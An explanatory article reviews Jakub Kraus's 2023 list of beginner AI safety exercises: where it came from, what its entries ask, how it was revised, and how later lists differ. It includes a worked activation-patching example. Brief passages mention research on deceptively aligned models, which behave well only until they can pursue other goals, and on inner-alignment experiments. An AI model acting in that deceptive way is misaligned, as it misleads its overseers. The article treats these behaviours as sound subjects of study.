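# Jakub Kraus's "List of technical AI safety exercises and projects" (2023)

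## Where the list came from and whom it was for

Jakub Kraus's *List of technical AI safety exercises and projects* is a page of links to tasks, project ideas and unsolved questions for people new to technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. Kraus, who ran an AI safety student group at the University of Michigan, posted the list on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 19 January 2023. LessWrong is a forum about human reasoning where much of the discussion concerns risks from advanced AI. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

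Kraus wrote that he intended to maintain the list in a Google document, and he encouraged readers to comment with suggestions. The post contains a copy of the document's contents from the day he published it in January, so it may not match later versions.

The student group was the Michigan AI Safety Initiative (MAISI), which Kraus introduced on the EA Forum as a new group the same day he posted the list. One of MAISI's aims is to launch students into AI safety careers, and a list of things to try fits that aim well. Kraus also taught beginners, and he notes in his long slide deck *Risks from advanced AI* that he led discussions for two online courses in the field. He was an organiser and teacher with some work as a research assistant, which probably explains why he gathered other people's problems instead of setting his own. He later wrote a newsletter and hosted a podcast at the Center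 for AI Policy, whose page *Jakub Kraus* lists him as technical content lead. He is now an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, according to Lawfare's author page *Jakub Kraus*.

### Exercises, projects and open problems

Kraus's title mentions exercises and projects, but the list also contains open problems, and many of its links lead to other lists. People in the field use these terms loosely, so it helps to define them.

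An exercise is a task that someone does mainly to learn, often with a known answer or a published result to compare with. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, set a typical one at its training camp for engineers, according to the schedule in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Participants wrote BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from scratch. They then loaded the real BERT's weights, the numbers a network acquires in training, into their own code. Correct code gives the same outputs as the original, so any difference means there is a bug.

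A project is a bounded piece of work meant to produce something others can use, such as an experiment, a tool or a summary. One small project is distillation, the field's term for writing up a difficult paper in plain language and posting the result.

An open problem is a research question that nobody has yet published a satisfactory answer to. Kraus's slides include one in a joke, where somebody asks whether a model is "deceptively aligned", meaning that it behaves well only until it has a chance to pursue other goals. An engineer can only offer to check "these giant inscrutable arrays of floating-point numbers", and how to work out the answer from those numbers is an open problem.

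A list of lists is a page whose entries are mostly other collections rather than single tasks. Kraus had posted one ten days before the exercises list, and had put it together a few months before that. The EA Forum's topic page *Effective altruism education* lists it as "List of lists of EA syllabi".

In practice, there is no sharp line between an exercise and an open problem. Richard Ngo, a researcher who also designed the field's main introductory course, published a few dozen tasks as *Alignment research exercises*. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Some of the tasks cover standard machine learning knowledge, and others are open research questions. Ngo rated the difficulty of each from one to three stars, but warned that he had not tried to solve them all and that the ratings might be well off. A beginner who gets stuck therefore cannot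 easily tell whether the cause is their own inexperience or the question itself.

### After the reading course

Ngo wrote the exercises because people found it hard to know where to start. He assumed readers already knew roughly what his course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), covered. In early 2023 it was the usual way into the field. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as a human across all kinds of tasks.) An effective altruism group in Cambridge ran the course online from 2021, and the team then became a separate non-profit called BlueDot Impact. For the round starting in February 2023, BlueDot planned eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion followed by a four-week capstone project, at around four hours a week.

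The reading was light enough to fit around a job. According to Reynolds's outline in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, each week's materials took about 80 to 110 minutes. They covered topics such as how designers can reward the wrong behaviour, how a system can carry the wrong goal into new situations, and how researchers try to study the inside of a neural network. Participants did make something in the capstone, but at four hours a week they had only about sixteen hours, enough for a summary or a very small experiment.

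The course's 2022 round drew 450 applicants, 342 of whom received offers, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot later estimated that only 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when it accepted them. Nine university groups ran the same curriculum on their own campuses that spring, including groups at Oxford, MIT and Stanford, according to *AI safety university groups*, a post from June 2022.

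Programmes that went beyond reading had far fewer places. One of them, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (now called MATS), pairs aspiring researchers with established ones and took 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the winter of 2022–23. When the organisers called for applications the previous autumn, under the name SERI MATS, they offered one to two hours of a mentor's time each week and warned that the selection questions could be quite hard. Applicants to one research stream had to attempt one of two sets of problems, one of which began with the open problem "Solve alignment given these relaxations".

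Commenting on the EA Forum as JakubK, Kraus recalled asking a MATS organiser at a conference in San Francisco about starting a rival programme at MIT. The organiser replied that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were then capable of that kind of mentoring. The remark is second-hand and the number is rough, but it is close to the 17 mentors in the winter cohort. If the organiser was right, raising money or recruiting more organisers could not have closed the gap quickly.

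The engineers' route was just as narrow. Redwood's camp had 28 participants in January 2022, when many more people applied than there were places, and Redwood expected to have room for about 40 that August. The camp was also full-time, with about eight hours of pair programming a day. Several readers commented on the announcement to ask for the materials so they could study without attending, and one of them later reported that the materials were not public.

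The August camp and the winter MATS cohort together had fewer than a hundred places, while a single round of the online course made 342 offers. The comparison is loose, because both programmes also took people who had never done AGISF, and many AGISF participants didn't want to become researchers. Some people who had finished the reading also joined a summer course called ML Safety Scholars, where 29% of students had already completed AGISF or a similar group, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Still, most people who finished the reading in 2022 and wanted to go further had to arrange the next step themselves.

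In September 2022, a forum user called ojorgensen described the problem in a short note titled *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*. People in the field widely accepted a starting point and had a fair idea of the conceptual, engineering and empirical work they wanted, ojorgensen wrote, but there was no clear guidance on getting from one to the other. ojorgensen called this an "upskilling gap". The main programmes depended on mentors, who had little time, so many people capable of useful work would have to train more independently. ojorgensen had not been through those programmes and presented all this as an impression, but the admission figures support it.

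The note then names nine resources, four for would-be engineers and five for people drawn to conceptual work. It ranks in-person study with a mentor as the best way to use them, followed by online study with a mentor, in-person study without one, online study without one, and, last by a wide margin, solo work. ojorgensen was unsure how much of the benefit came from the mentor and how much from being around enthusiastic people. He or she suspected that mentors mattered less for some engineering work than for conceptual work, where a learner has to develop taste in research questions.

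So ojorgensen wanted organisers to run more programmes, both online groups working through the existing resources together and in-person versions in places with enough people, such as Oxford, Berkeley and London. A public list is much easier to provide because it needs no mentor or timetable, and anyone can use it the day it appears. But it most easily reaches people working alone, which is the way of learning ojorgensen rated lowest.

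### From a Michigan handout to a public list

Kraus encountered the gap while running the technical track of AGISF at Michigan in the autumn term of 2022. Michigan had not been among the nine universities in the spring count. When the programme ended, he gave the participants a "next steps" document of ideas for what to do afterwards. He then refined it for the public and posted parts of it on the EA Forum as "Next steps after AGISF at UMich" on 25 January 2023, six days after the exercises list.

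Much of that post is career advice. Kraus encourages readers to apply for a session with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social benefit. He points them to a board of jobs and internships and to a stipend for students doing research on machine learning safety, and he recommends the computer vision class that he calls the best course in his department. The post also includes a long annotated list of organisations, but Kraus tells readers not to apply blindly to every job with "AI safety" in the description. He thought humanity needed more time to prepare for advanced AI and opposed most work that shortened that time, including some of the work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

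Kraus considers it extreme either to learn everything before doing anything or to start at once and pick up the background as needed. He tells readers to experiment somewhere in between. Under this advice, someone who has just finished an eight-week course can start on the exercises list without first spending a year on mathematics and programming.

Under the heading "Personal projects and exercises", the post links to "Technical AI safety exercises and projects" for things to try. Kraus also suggests working on a project with a friend, which ojorgensen's ranking places clearly above working alone. One reader replied that students had been asking for more concrete things to do during or after AGISF. It is uncertain whether the list began as part of the Michigan handout, but by late January readers could use the post for general direction and the list to find something to do on a free weekend.

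To explain why practice matters, Kraus quotes Scott Young, who writes about how people learn. Young says that all skill depends on practice, and that shutting the book and trying to recall its contents is among the most effective ways to study. He adds that recall beat more complicated techniques in head-to-head trials and works even without feedback.

That last claim will appeal most to someone without a mentor, but it covers less than a newcomer might hope. Recall practice helps people remember what they have read. It would help an AGISF graduate explain, a month later, what goal misgeneralisation is (a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there). But remembering the concept is little evidence that the graduate can choose a good research question or notice a hole in an argument. Feedback matters a great deal for those skills, and exercises differ in how much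 they provide. Someone rebuilding BERT learns from the computer within minutes that something is wrong, while someone writing an essay on why a safety proposal would fail may get no feedback until a more experienced reader takes an interest.

Redwood Research had designed its camp around small implementation tasks. Buck Shlegeris, who wrote the curriculum's rationale, preferred them to reading papers or replicating whole ones because he thought people learned faster with much faster feedback. By that reasoning, a public list should help aspiring engineers more than aspiring theorists. ojorgensen's guess about where mentors matter supports the same conclusion.

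The exercises list was one of several compilations Kraus posted that winter, most of them forum posts linking to a Google document. In December 2022 he compiled *Best introductory overviews of AGI safety*, which sorted introductions by whether they suited a popular audience or AI researchers, and he made a "Big list of AI safety videos" with tips for running discussion groups around them. He stopped updating his list of syllabi after a reader showed him a fuller collection from a group in Eindhoven, and he directed people to that collection instead.

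## What the January 2023 version asks a newcomer to do

The list Kraus pasted into his posts in January 2023 is about a page long. Its 33 lines make up 24 entries, counting each main item together with the links and notes under it. The total could reasonably be one or two lower. For instance, Kraus suggests implementing a key paper in deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial, error and reward), and the next line, which points to advice on replicating papers, could be counted as part of the same entry.

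The entries fall into four kinds, though Kraus did not sort them. Nine offer open problems or project ideas. They include Neel Nanda's 200 problems in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its output), mathematical problems from a research organisation called ALTER, and AI Safety Ideas, a site where Apart Research collects projects. Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris each have an entry, as does AGISF's project page.

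Six entries are mainly for building skills. They are the two on papers, Gabriel Mukobi's guide for research engineers, Ngo's exercises, ten more exercises from a writer called Akash, and the SERI MATS application questions, which Kraus suggests answering whether or not the reader is applying. Another six are hackathons, prizes and sources of money. Apart Research's hackathons take up the most space, and Kraus links to past events, winning projects and instructions for running one at a school. Three entries are about writing and thinking. Kraus suggests explaining or reviewing existing work, summarising something from a reading list, and forming independent views on AI safety "without stress".

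Some entries belong to more than one kind. Ngo's, for example, also links to a list of conceptual research projects. The entries differ even more in size. Nanda's takes one line and leads to more than 200 problems, while another reads only "Daniel Filan idea".

### What lies behind the links

Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* comes first on the list and is the only entry Kraus calls highly recommended. The guide assumes only an interest in the work. It has seven levels, a structure borrowed from role-playing games, and starts with an introductory reading course. The reader then studies programming, machine learning, deep learning and transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) before reimplementing papers and, finally, running original experiments.

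Each level has goals that a learner can check. The learner completes one to three deep learning projects of 10 to 20 hours each at Level 4, reproduces the main results of at least five papers at Level 6, and publishes or shares some original research at Level 7. Mukobi estimates 100 to 200 hours for each level, so the whole guide would take 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. The estimate is very rough, and Mukobi had not yet worked as a research engineer or done everything in the guide. The advice on papers has better support. Mukobi asked people at most of the organisations doing experimental safety work, and they all said that quickly implementing a recent paper builds useful skills and distinguishes a strong candidate.

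Mukobi puts another entry on Kraus's list, Shlegeris's "fun ML engineering projects", at Level 6, among the papers to reimplement. AI Safety Ideas, Ngo's conceptual projects and the Center for AI Safety's list of open problems are at Level 7, after roughly 600 to 1,200 hours of study. Kraus lists these three among tasks that an AGISF graduate could finish in an evening.

Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) also suits an advanced learner. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that its training rewarded. In one of his five proposed experiments, a researcher trains an agent that can see the reward it received on its previous step, then tampers with that signal at test time. The agent should keep pursuing the original goal if that is what it learned, but change its behavior if it learned to follow the signal. A finished study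 would compare this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees the next reward before acting.

Hubinger explains why each experiment matters and how to extend it, but he does not grade the experiments by difficulty or estimate how long they would take. He assumes readers can already build such agents and design environments for them. He calls the post "mostly just a brain dump" and expects every proposal to need a lot more work. He offered to talk to anyone seriously considering one, which is more help than most entries provide.

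Ngo rates the difficulty of the tasks in *Alignment research exercises* from one to three stars, though the ratings are partly guesses. They don't account for how long a task takes, and many of the tasks require reading a paper first. One-star tasks include playing OpenAI's version of a debate game and working out how much information different types of human feedback convey. One three-star task is to write a proposal for the ELK prize, a contest on getting an AI system to report what it knows. The result is usually a short written argument, a proof or an estimate.

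Many of Ngo's exercises link to answers, which should help someone studying alone, though an answer is not always enough. One reader tried the exercise on why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (a scheme in which an AI system learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with them) doesn't solve the alignment problem. The reader could not see how the linked answer was relevant and posted a different one.

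Another reader was surprised that the list had no interpretability exercises and suggested one on investigating the neurons of some new type of network. Ngo was keen to add interpretability exercises but thought this one was too broad, because people would struggle to know where to start or how much progress they were making.

Nanda's problems largely meet that objection. They range from small networks trained to sort lists, through real language models, to the tools researchers use to study both. Nanda grades them from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation, and a B problem is a substantial but approachable project. He calls the grades rough and subjective, especially the time estimates. He also expects readers to know how a transformer works, preferably from having coded one, and recommends his own software library, TransformerLens, for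 the experiments.

The sequence runs to many long posts, and one reader, Jay Bailey, wanted a single document with all the problems, ideally sorted by difficulty. Bailey made one and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*. Another reader, Kunvar, turned it into a table with filters, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Of the 177 problems in the table's first five categories, 29 are graded A. These include problems that the spreadsheet grades A to C, so at most about one problem in six is clearly meant for beginners.

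Bailey's *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* also shows what finished work looks like, in a column of links. For sorting fixed-length lists, a problem rated A, the link leads to a code repository. For finding the larger or smaller of two numbers, also rated A, it leads to a notebook that mixes code and commentary. For how language models recall facts, rated C, it leads to a research paper. Nanda has since marked his list as out of date, and he co-wrote a review of the field with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) that is also called *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

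### One exercise, worked through

Problem 6.15, graded A, comes from Nanda's post on research tools, *200 COP in MI: Techniques, Tooling and Automation*. It builds on an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues to find where a language model stores facts. They used activation patching, copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another, ten neighbouring layers at a time. Nanda asks how the results change when layers are copied one at a time.

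The exercise needs two prompts that differ in one fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The right answers are Paris and Rome. The experimenter also needs a score for how strongly the model favours Paris. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a number called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome as the score.

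The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations, the numbers that each part of the network produces along the way. Suppose the score is 4, which makes Paris about 55 times as probable as Rome.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and compute the same score, still Paris minus Rome. Suppose it is −4, so Rome is now about 55 times as probable as Paris.
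3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one layer, at the position of the landmark's name, with the saved output from the clean run. Let the rest of the network carry on from there. Suppose the score is 2.

The share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75.

These scores are made up, but researchers do use the formula. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models that miscount the letters in a word. They kept only pairs of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores were more than 0.5 apart, because dividing by a tiny difference would make the share meaningless. They also found negative shares in some late layers, where the patch pushed the model further from the right answer.

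To solve Nanda's problem, the learner repeats the third run for every layer, tries several more facts, and compares the results with those from blocks of ten layers. The prompts have to line up piece by piece, or the copied numbers are put in the wrong positions. A free online notebook can run a model large enough for this. The learner can check for bugs by copying every activation, which must give a share of exactly 1, and then copying none, which must give 0.

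In the example, copying one activation was enough to change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Nanda considers this good evidence that the activation held the key information distinguishing the two prompts. But the layer may only be passing on information that earlier layers computed, so the result doesn't show that the layer does three quarters of the computation or that the fact is stored there.

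Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the problem using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Copying in the neuron's clean output restores the answer completely, but copying in the early component's clean output restores nothing because "Peace" is still missing, even though the circuit needs that component. For the same reason, the shares for different layers need not add up to 1.

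A learner can catch some of this by patching in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which components the model needs. This finds every component in the Nobel example, but it can still mislead when a network has backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which researchers disabled an important component and others compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled component looked less important than it was.

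The score would also rise from −4 to 2 if the patch left the Paris logit unchanged and lowered the Rome logit by 6, which could happen if the patch merely damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each answer's logit separately. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of research, warns that patching can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. The result also applies only to the prompts in the experiment. The experiment would miss a component that responds to any landmark in the same way, because swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum doesn't change what that component does.

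So a beginner can get a numerical result within an afternoon and still misread it. A learner without a mentor has to know about these pitfalls to look for them. Nanda listed finding cases where activation patching breaks as a separate problem and graded it B.

### Choosing from the list

Kraus gives readers little help in choosing among the 24 entries. Only four have any description beyond titles and links. He recommends Mukobi's guide for people at various skill levels, says that the Center for AI Safety offers student stipends and that a brainstorm on demonstrating deception "has some ideas", and warns that many of ALTER's problems are mathematical. No entry has a difficulty rating or a time estimate.

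The order doesn't help much either. AI Alignment Awards, a contest for research on unsolved problems, comes second, while the suggestion to summarise a reading, probably the easiest task on the page, comes last.

There is still a good case for making a list this way, because such a list is quick to write and easy to extend. A mathematician, a programmer and someone who likes explaining things could each find something to try, and newcomers often don't know yet which of these they are. Mukobi warns them against specialising too early. Grading the tasks would also have forced Kraus to guess about work he may never have tried. If Ngo was unsure how hard his own exercises were, Kraus would have been even less sure about other people's. Participants in Kraus's own group could ask him where to start.

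A stranger who found the list online had to sort it alone, with less knowledge than anyone else involved. The linked works do not share a scale. Ngo's stars don't account for time, Nanda's letters combine time and difficulty, Mukobi's levels describe how much the learner already knows, and Hubinger gives no grades. A beginner cannot tell whether a two-star exercise is easier than a B problem without understanding both. Bailey wanted help sorting one list that a researcher had already graded, while Kraus's readers faced several lists at once, most of them ungraded.

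A short note on each entry, such as "one evening, no coding" or "needs reinforcement learning experience", would have removed much of this burden. Kraus would not have had to judge every task himself, because Mukobi had already sorted several of the same lists into levels.

Kraus's strongest recommendation is Mukobi's guide, which at least gives readers an order to follow. But Mukobi warns that following it on one's own will be "extremely difficult" and that people may well fail for lack of support rather than skill. Mukobi advises finding a mentor and some people to study with.

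## How the list was revised and how later lists of lists differ

On 17 March 2023, about two months after posting the list, Kraus added a line at the top of the post saying that he had reorganised the Google document and added some governance projects. These projects concern the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, so the word "technical" in the title no longer described the whole list. Kraus left the title and the January text unchanged.

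### The move to AISafety.info

Two readers who commented on LessWrong also affected the document. One offered a link to a wish-list of big projects, and Kraus added it. The other asked him to put the document in the Google Drive folder of AISafety.info, a volunteer-written website that answers questions about AI safety. Every page there has a question as its title, so the reader asked for "a question-shaped title". Kraus agreed, and the list became AISafety.info's *What are some exercises and projects I can try?*

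A copy of that page from October 2024 has 32 main entries, up from 24 in January 2023. Twenty of the 32 come from the original list, many word for word, and twelve are new. The copy has a few empty bullets, apparently where bare links dropped out, so it shows additions more reliably than removals.

The entries are now grouped under three headings: twenty under technical AI safety, five under policy, strategy and governance, and seven under a heading that covers both. The last group includes the tasks that suit almost anyone, such as summarising a reading or explaining existing work. A short introduction calls the document "somewhat organized" and suggests joining an online AI safety community to ask for feedback or ideas. This advice, which was not in the January list, might help a reader who has no mentor or study group.

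It is unclear how many of the revisions Kraus made himself, because the site's volunteers could also edit the page. Some of the revisions can be dated. The entry for AI Alignment Awards now describes it as a contest that ended in May 2023, and a new entry links to research directions from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a funding programme announced in December 2023. So someone was still updating the list at least eleven months after Kraus said he intended to maintain it.

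AISafety.info had a second version of the list, *What are some AI governance exercises and projects I can try?* It is introduced as a policy-focused list, and the first entry is a set of research ideas from GovAI, a governance research centre. Almost everything after that is technical or general, including Hubinger's experiments and the suggestion to implement a deep reinforcement learning paper, so a public policy student would find little there. Several entries keep wording from January 2023 that differs on the main page, which suggests that the governance page probably began as an older copy of Kraus's document that nobody finished adapting.

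The governance page improves one entry, the unexplained "Daniel Filan idea", with a note saying that the idea is to study competent misgeneralisation without reference to a goal. That means studying the same kind of failure as goal misgeneralisation without first having to say what goal the system is pursuing.

The main page was still recommended in mid-2025, when 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) listed it first among eight suggestions for projects and upskilling, under the shorter title "What are some projects I can try?"

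### What the new entries involve

Two of the twelve new entries link to sections of "A central directory for open research questions", which the editors describe as a list of links to projects, like their own document. The additions gave readers more to choose from, but anyone who follows these two links has to go through a second list of lists and then a collection of questions before reaching something to work on.

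Other new entries are more specific. One suggests ways to expand on *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The paper's method searches a language model's activations for a sign of whether the model treats a statement as true. It needs no human labels because it relies on a statement and its negation, which should get opposite answers. A learner can start from this method and change one part of it, which is easier than inventing a research question.

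There are also open problems from Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like the brain, and project ideas from Owain Evans and Stuart Armstrong. The governance entries include questions about compute (the processing power that AI developers need) and the projects from the final week of a governance course.

The most helpful description accompanies a list that Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote for final-year undergraduates in 2021. He explains that the projects are about software engineering, not specifically machine learning or AI safety. He adds that most of his ideas in those two areas stay at Anthropic and that students probably couldn't carry them out anyway. The editors recommend his list for people who want engineering careers in AI safety. A reader can decide from these few lines whether to open the link.

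Few other entries have anything comparable, and none has a difficulty rating or a time estimate. Volunteers did write advice in prose elsewhere on the site. *How can I do machine learning programming work to help with AI alignment?* suggests contributing to open-source projects at Eleuther, a research group, and asking people there which projects help with alignment and which mainly make AI more capable. Asking the same question could also help someone choosing a paper to implement from Kraus's list.

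### How entries go out of date

Some of the January 2023 entries were already old or would soon expire. The SERI MATS questions came from a closed application round, Kraus had marked a set of creative grants as "old", and he described an essay contest as upcoming. Outdated research problems are harder to spot than contests past their end date, because a problem can lose its value without any announcement when somebody solves it or researchers find a better approach.

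On 19 July 2024, Nanda added a notice to the introduction of his series *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, calling it "fairly out of date". He hoped it was still useful for historical reasons, but no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. His example was sparse autoencoders, which the series doesn't discuss and which he now considered one of the more interesting areas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

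The series had been one of the strongest entries on Kraus's list and was less than two years old. Three months after Nanda's notice, the AISafety.info page still linked to the series without a warning, although someone had marked the contest as over.

Anyone who follows the link sees the notice immediately. Linking to other people's work instead of copying it lets the original author post one correction for every list that links there. But readers have to open the link to see the correction, and someone choosing among 32 entries will not open them all.

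Nanda's warning is also about research, but an outdated research problem can still be a good exercise. Comparing patches of one layer with patches of ten teaches the same technique as it did in 2022. If somebody has since published an answer, learners can check their work against it. A beginner who wants practice has less reason to avoid the old problems than one who hopes to discover something new. Neither Kraus nor the later editors separated practice entries from research entries, so readers have to do that themselves.

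*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a more current guide to the research than the older series, but it lacks graded tasks for beginners, so it only partly replaces that series.

### When a fuller list already exists

Kraus took a different approach with "List of lists of EA syllabi", which he posted on the EA Forum on 9 January 2023. He had made it while looking for seminar-style programmes that a university group could run. He wrote that most of the work was already done because he could draw on four existing collections, including one of official university courses and one of courses about effective altruism. His own additions were mainly courses on AI. One reader noticed that the list had almost no economics courses and few focused on empirical work.

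The reader who pointed Kraus to the Eindhoven collection had already added all of Kraus's links to it, and many more. Kraus replied that the collection was better than his own list and that he would add to it from then on.

That collection, *Masterdoc of EA community building resources (EA Syllabi Collection)*, was 38 pages long. Its compiler saved every relevant resource they found, went through other people's lists, and updated the document regularly. The compiler did not necessarily endorse the contents, warned that the document was "probably really overwhelming", and suggested using the table of contents or searching for a keyword.

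Merging the lists made sense for syllabi, because an organiser who wants a course on, say, animal welfare can search for it and judge the results more easily in one complete document than in five overlapping ones. Someone looking for a first project in AI safety may not know what to search for, so expanding Kraus's list to 38 pages would probably have made it harder for them to use, even if the exercises were better.

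### Gordi's list from 2025

On 27 October 2025, Veronica Gordi posted "List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety" on LessWrong, with a link to a Notion version. Its title resembles that of Kraus's syllabi list, but its contents are closer to his exercises list. Gordi does not mention Kraus or the AISafety.info page, and there is no documented link between Gordi's list and either of Kraus's. Both compilers wanted to help people who did not know where to start, which is enough to explain the similarity.

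| | Kraus, January 2023 | AISafety.info, October 2024 | Gordi, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 24 entries | 32 entries | About 20 research entries, plus activities for groups |
| Entries devoted to evaluations | None | None | 3 |
| Entries devoted to governance | None | 5 | 3 |
| Descriptions | Few | Few | Many, mostly quoted from the linked works |
| Nanda's 200 problems | Included | Included without a warning | Marked as outdated |

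Gordi usually leaves out anything from before 2024, except earlier versions of newer lists and older works whose authors update them often. A short section at the end also has older posts that Gordi considers still relevant. Almost everything on Kraus's January list would be too old under the 2024 cutoff. Of Kraus's 24 entries, only Nanda's problems clearly reappear, and Gordi mentions them only in a note under the newer review.

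Several people are on both lists, though. Mukobi, whose guide Kraus recommended most strongly, co-wrote a paper on open problems in technical AI governance with many others. Shlegeris contributed to a set of project proposals from Redwood Research, and Nanda helped write two of the entries on interpretability. These researchers were still proposing work for others to do, but on different problems than before.

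An age limit is easy to apply without expert judgement. It would have excluded Nanda's problems even if nobody applying it knew about sparse autoencoders. But it applies equally to research problems and exercises, and old exercises can still be useful. Ngo's question about how much information different kinds of human feedback convey is as good for practice as it was in 2022, and so is rebuilding a standard network from scratch.

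The attention to evaluations reflects a change in the field. Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Kraus's January list included a hackathon on testing AI and a competition for designing safety benchmarks, but no collection of evaluation projects. Gordi links to Marius Hobbhahn's collection of more than 100 suggestions, which more than 20 experts helped compile over four months. Hobbhahn thinks evals are especially accessible to newcomers because the work is hands-on and requires little background knowledge. Gordi's governance entries include a collection of 78 research ideas and a post about eleven "orphaned" policies that readers can take up.

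Gordi's descriptions are the clearest improvement on Kraus's format. They come from the linked works, and some make the prerequisites obvious. For example, Cole Wyeth's problems concern AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Wyeth assumes that readers have Jan Leike's doctoral thesis on hand and says that nearly all the problems require some reading, even for people with a strong mathematical background. Kraus's note on ALTER's mathematical problems gave a similar warning in much less detail.

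Another quotation comes from someone recruiting applicants for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One suggested project is to get companies and governments to agree on which test results would be alarming enough to require action. Whoever took it on would probably have to be senior enough for people to answer their emails, so a student can rule it out.

Quotations have drawbacks too. Authors present their own projects as exciting, and a quotation can go out of date along with its source. The same recruiting post says that applications close in one week, and Gordi notes that the funding call no longer accepts proposals. So a list of recent material already contained an expired opportunity, much as Kraus's had.

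Gordi also suggests activities for student groups, such as running courses, inviting speakers, making subtitles for AI safety videos, and volunteering for existing organisations. The list labels two activities, watching videos together and holding a reading group, as "low effort". For volunteer work, it points to *AISafety.com*. Volunteers built that site, which is separate from AISafety.info, as a "list-of-lists" because people told them they had trouble finding the right resources. Kraus had included instructions for running a hackathon at a school, but most of his entries were things to do alone.

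The research entries still lack estimates of difficulty and time. Gordi recognised the problem, asked readers to help estimate both for every link, and planned to do it later. Good estimates would take a lot of work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey that organises 800 links, took its compilers about two hours per entry, which is partly why they call it shallow. At the same rate, Kraus would have needed about 48 hours to assess his 24 entries, and longer to try the exercises.

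## What is known about its use and about whether such lists help

Kraus's post has 41 points and five comments on LessWrong. Established users' votes count for more there, so the score isn't a count of voters. The post has the fourth-highest score of the 14 in the site's archive from 19 January 2023. An instalment of Nanda's 200 problems published the same day has 24 points, but it takes half an hour to read, compared with a minute for Kraus's post.

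The comments all concern changes to the document, and nobody mentions trying a task. Kraus's copy on the EA Forum has no comments and, apparently, a score of 15. It was also easy to miss, because the forum's topic page *AI safety resources and materials*, where a newcomer might look first, lists four other posts by Kraus but not this one.

AISafety.info took over the list and kept adding to it, which is the clearest sign that anyone valued it. There is no evidence that a course assigned it. Kraus linked to it in his advice for people finishing AGISF at Michigan, but what they did with it is unknown. BlueDot Impact wrote its own list of ideas for its alignment course. In that list, it refers people interested in mechanistic interpretability to Nanda's problems and encourages participants to try finding a project themselves first, as good practice in deciding which work matters. *Unit 1*, from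 a 2026 BlueDot Impact project course, includes the annual shallow review and a set of 30-hour projects among its resources.

Nobody has published a count of the people who used Kraus's list or of the projects they finished, so any judgement about whether it helped must rely on evidence about similar lists and about programmes for similar newcomers.

### What people say about similar lists

One beginner on LessWrong called two lists "tremendously useful". These were Ngo's list of conceptual research projects, which Kraus also links to, and an earlier list of Nanda's about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. After reading them, the beginner had a clearer idea of which projects would test their fit for research and might also contribute something, but did not report finishing a project. The beginner asked for more ideas and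 for links to other people's lists, which is roughly what Kraus's page offers.

Researchers have praised such lists too. In July 2024 Lee Sharkey posted *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* for the interpretability team at Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The team had more ideas than it could pursue. Sharkey wrote that earlier lists, such as Nanda's, had been "very useful for people breaking into the field", but that many of Nanda's problems were no longer at the frontier of research. Nanda agreed in the comments. Another reader suggested adding a notice to the old posts, and the warning on Nanda's series is dated the day after Sharkey's post.

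Apollo's list puts a team member's name beside each idea and invites readers to get in touch. One idea is to find as many simple rules as possible inside a tiny model trained on children's stories, write them as ordinary code, and compare the code's performance with the model's. Someone who gets stuck on this project knows whom to ask, whereas few entries on Kraus's list give readers someone to contact.

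Sharkey gives no figures for how many people the earlier lists helped. Researchers at Apollo mostly meet people who entered the field, and a beginner who gave up on a list after an evening has little reason to post about it. So the praise is good evidence that lists helped some people, but very weak evidence of how often they do.

### Evidence from courses and fellowships

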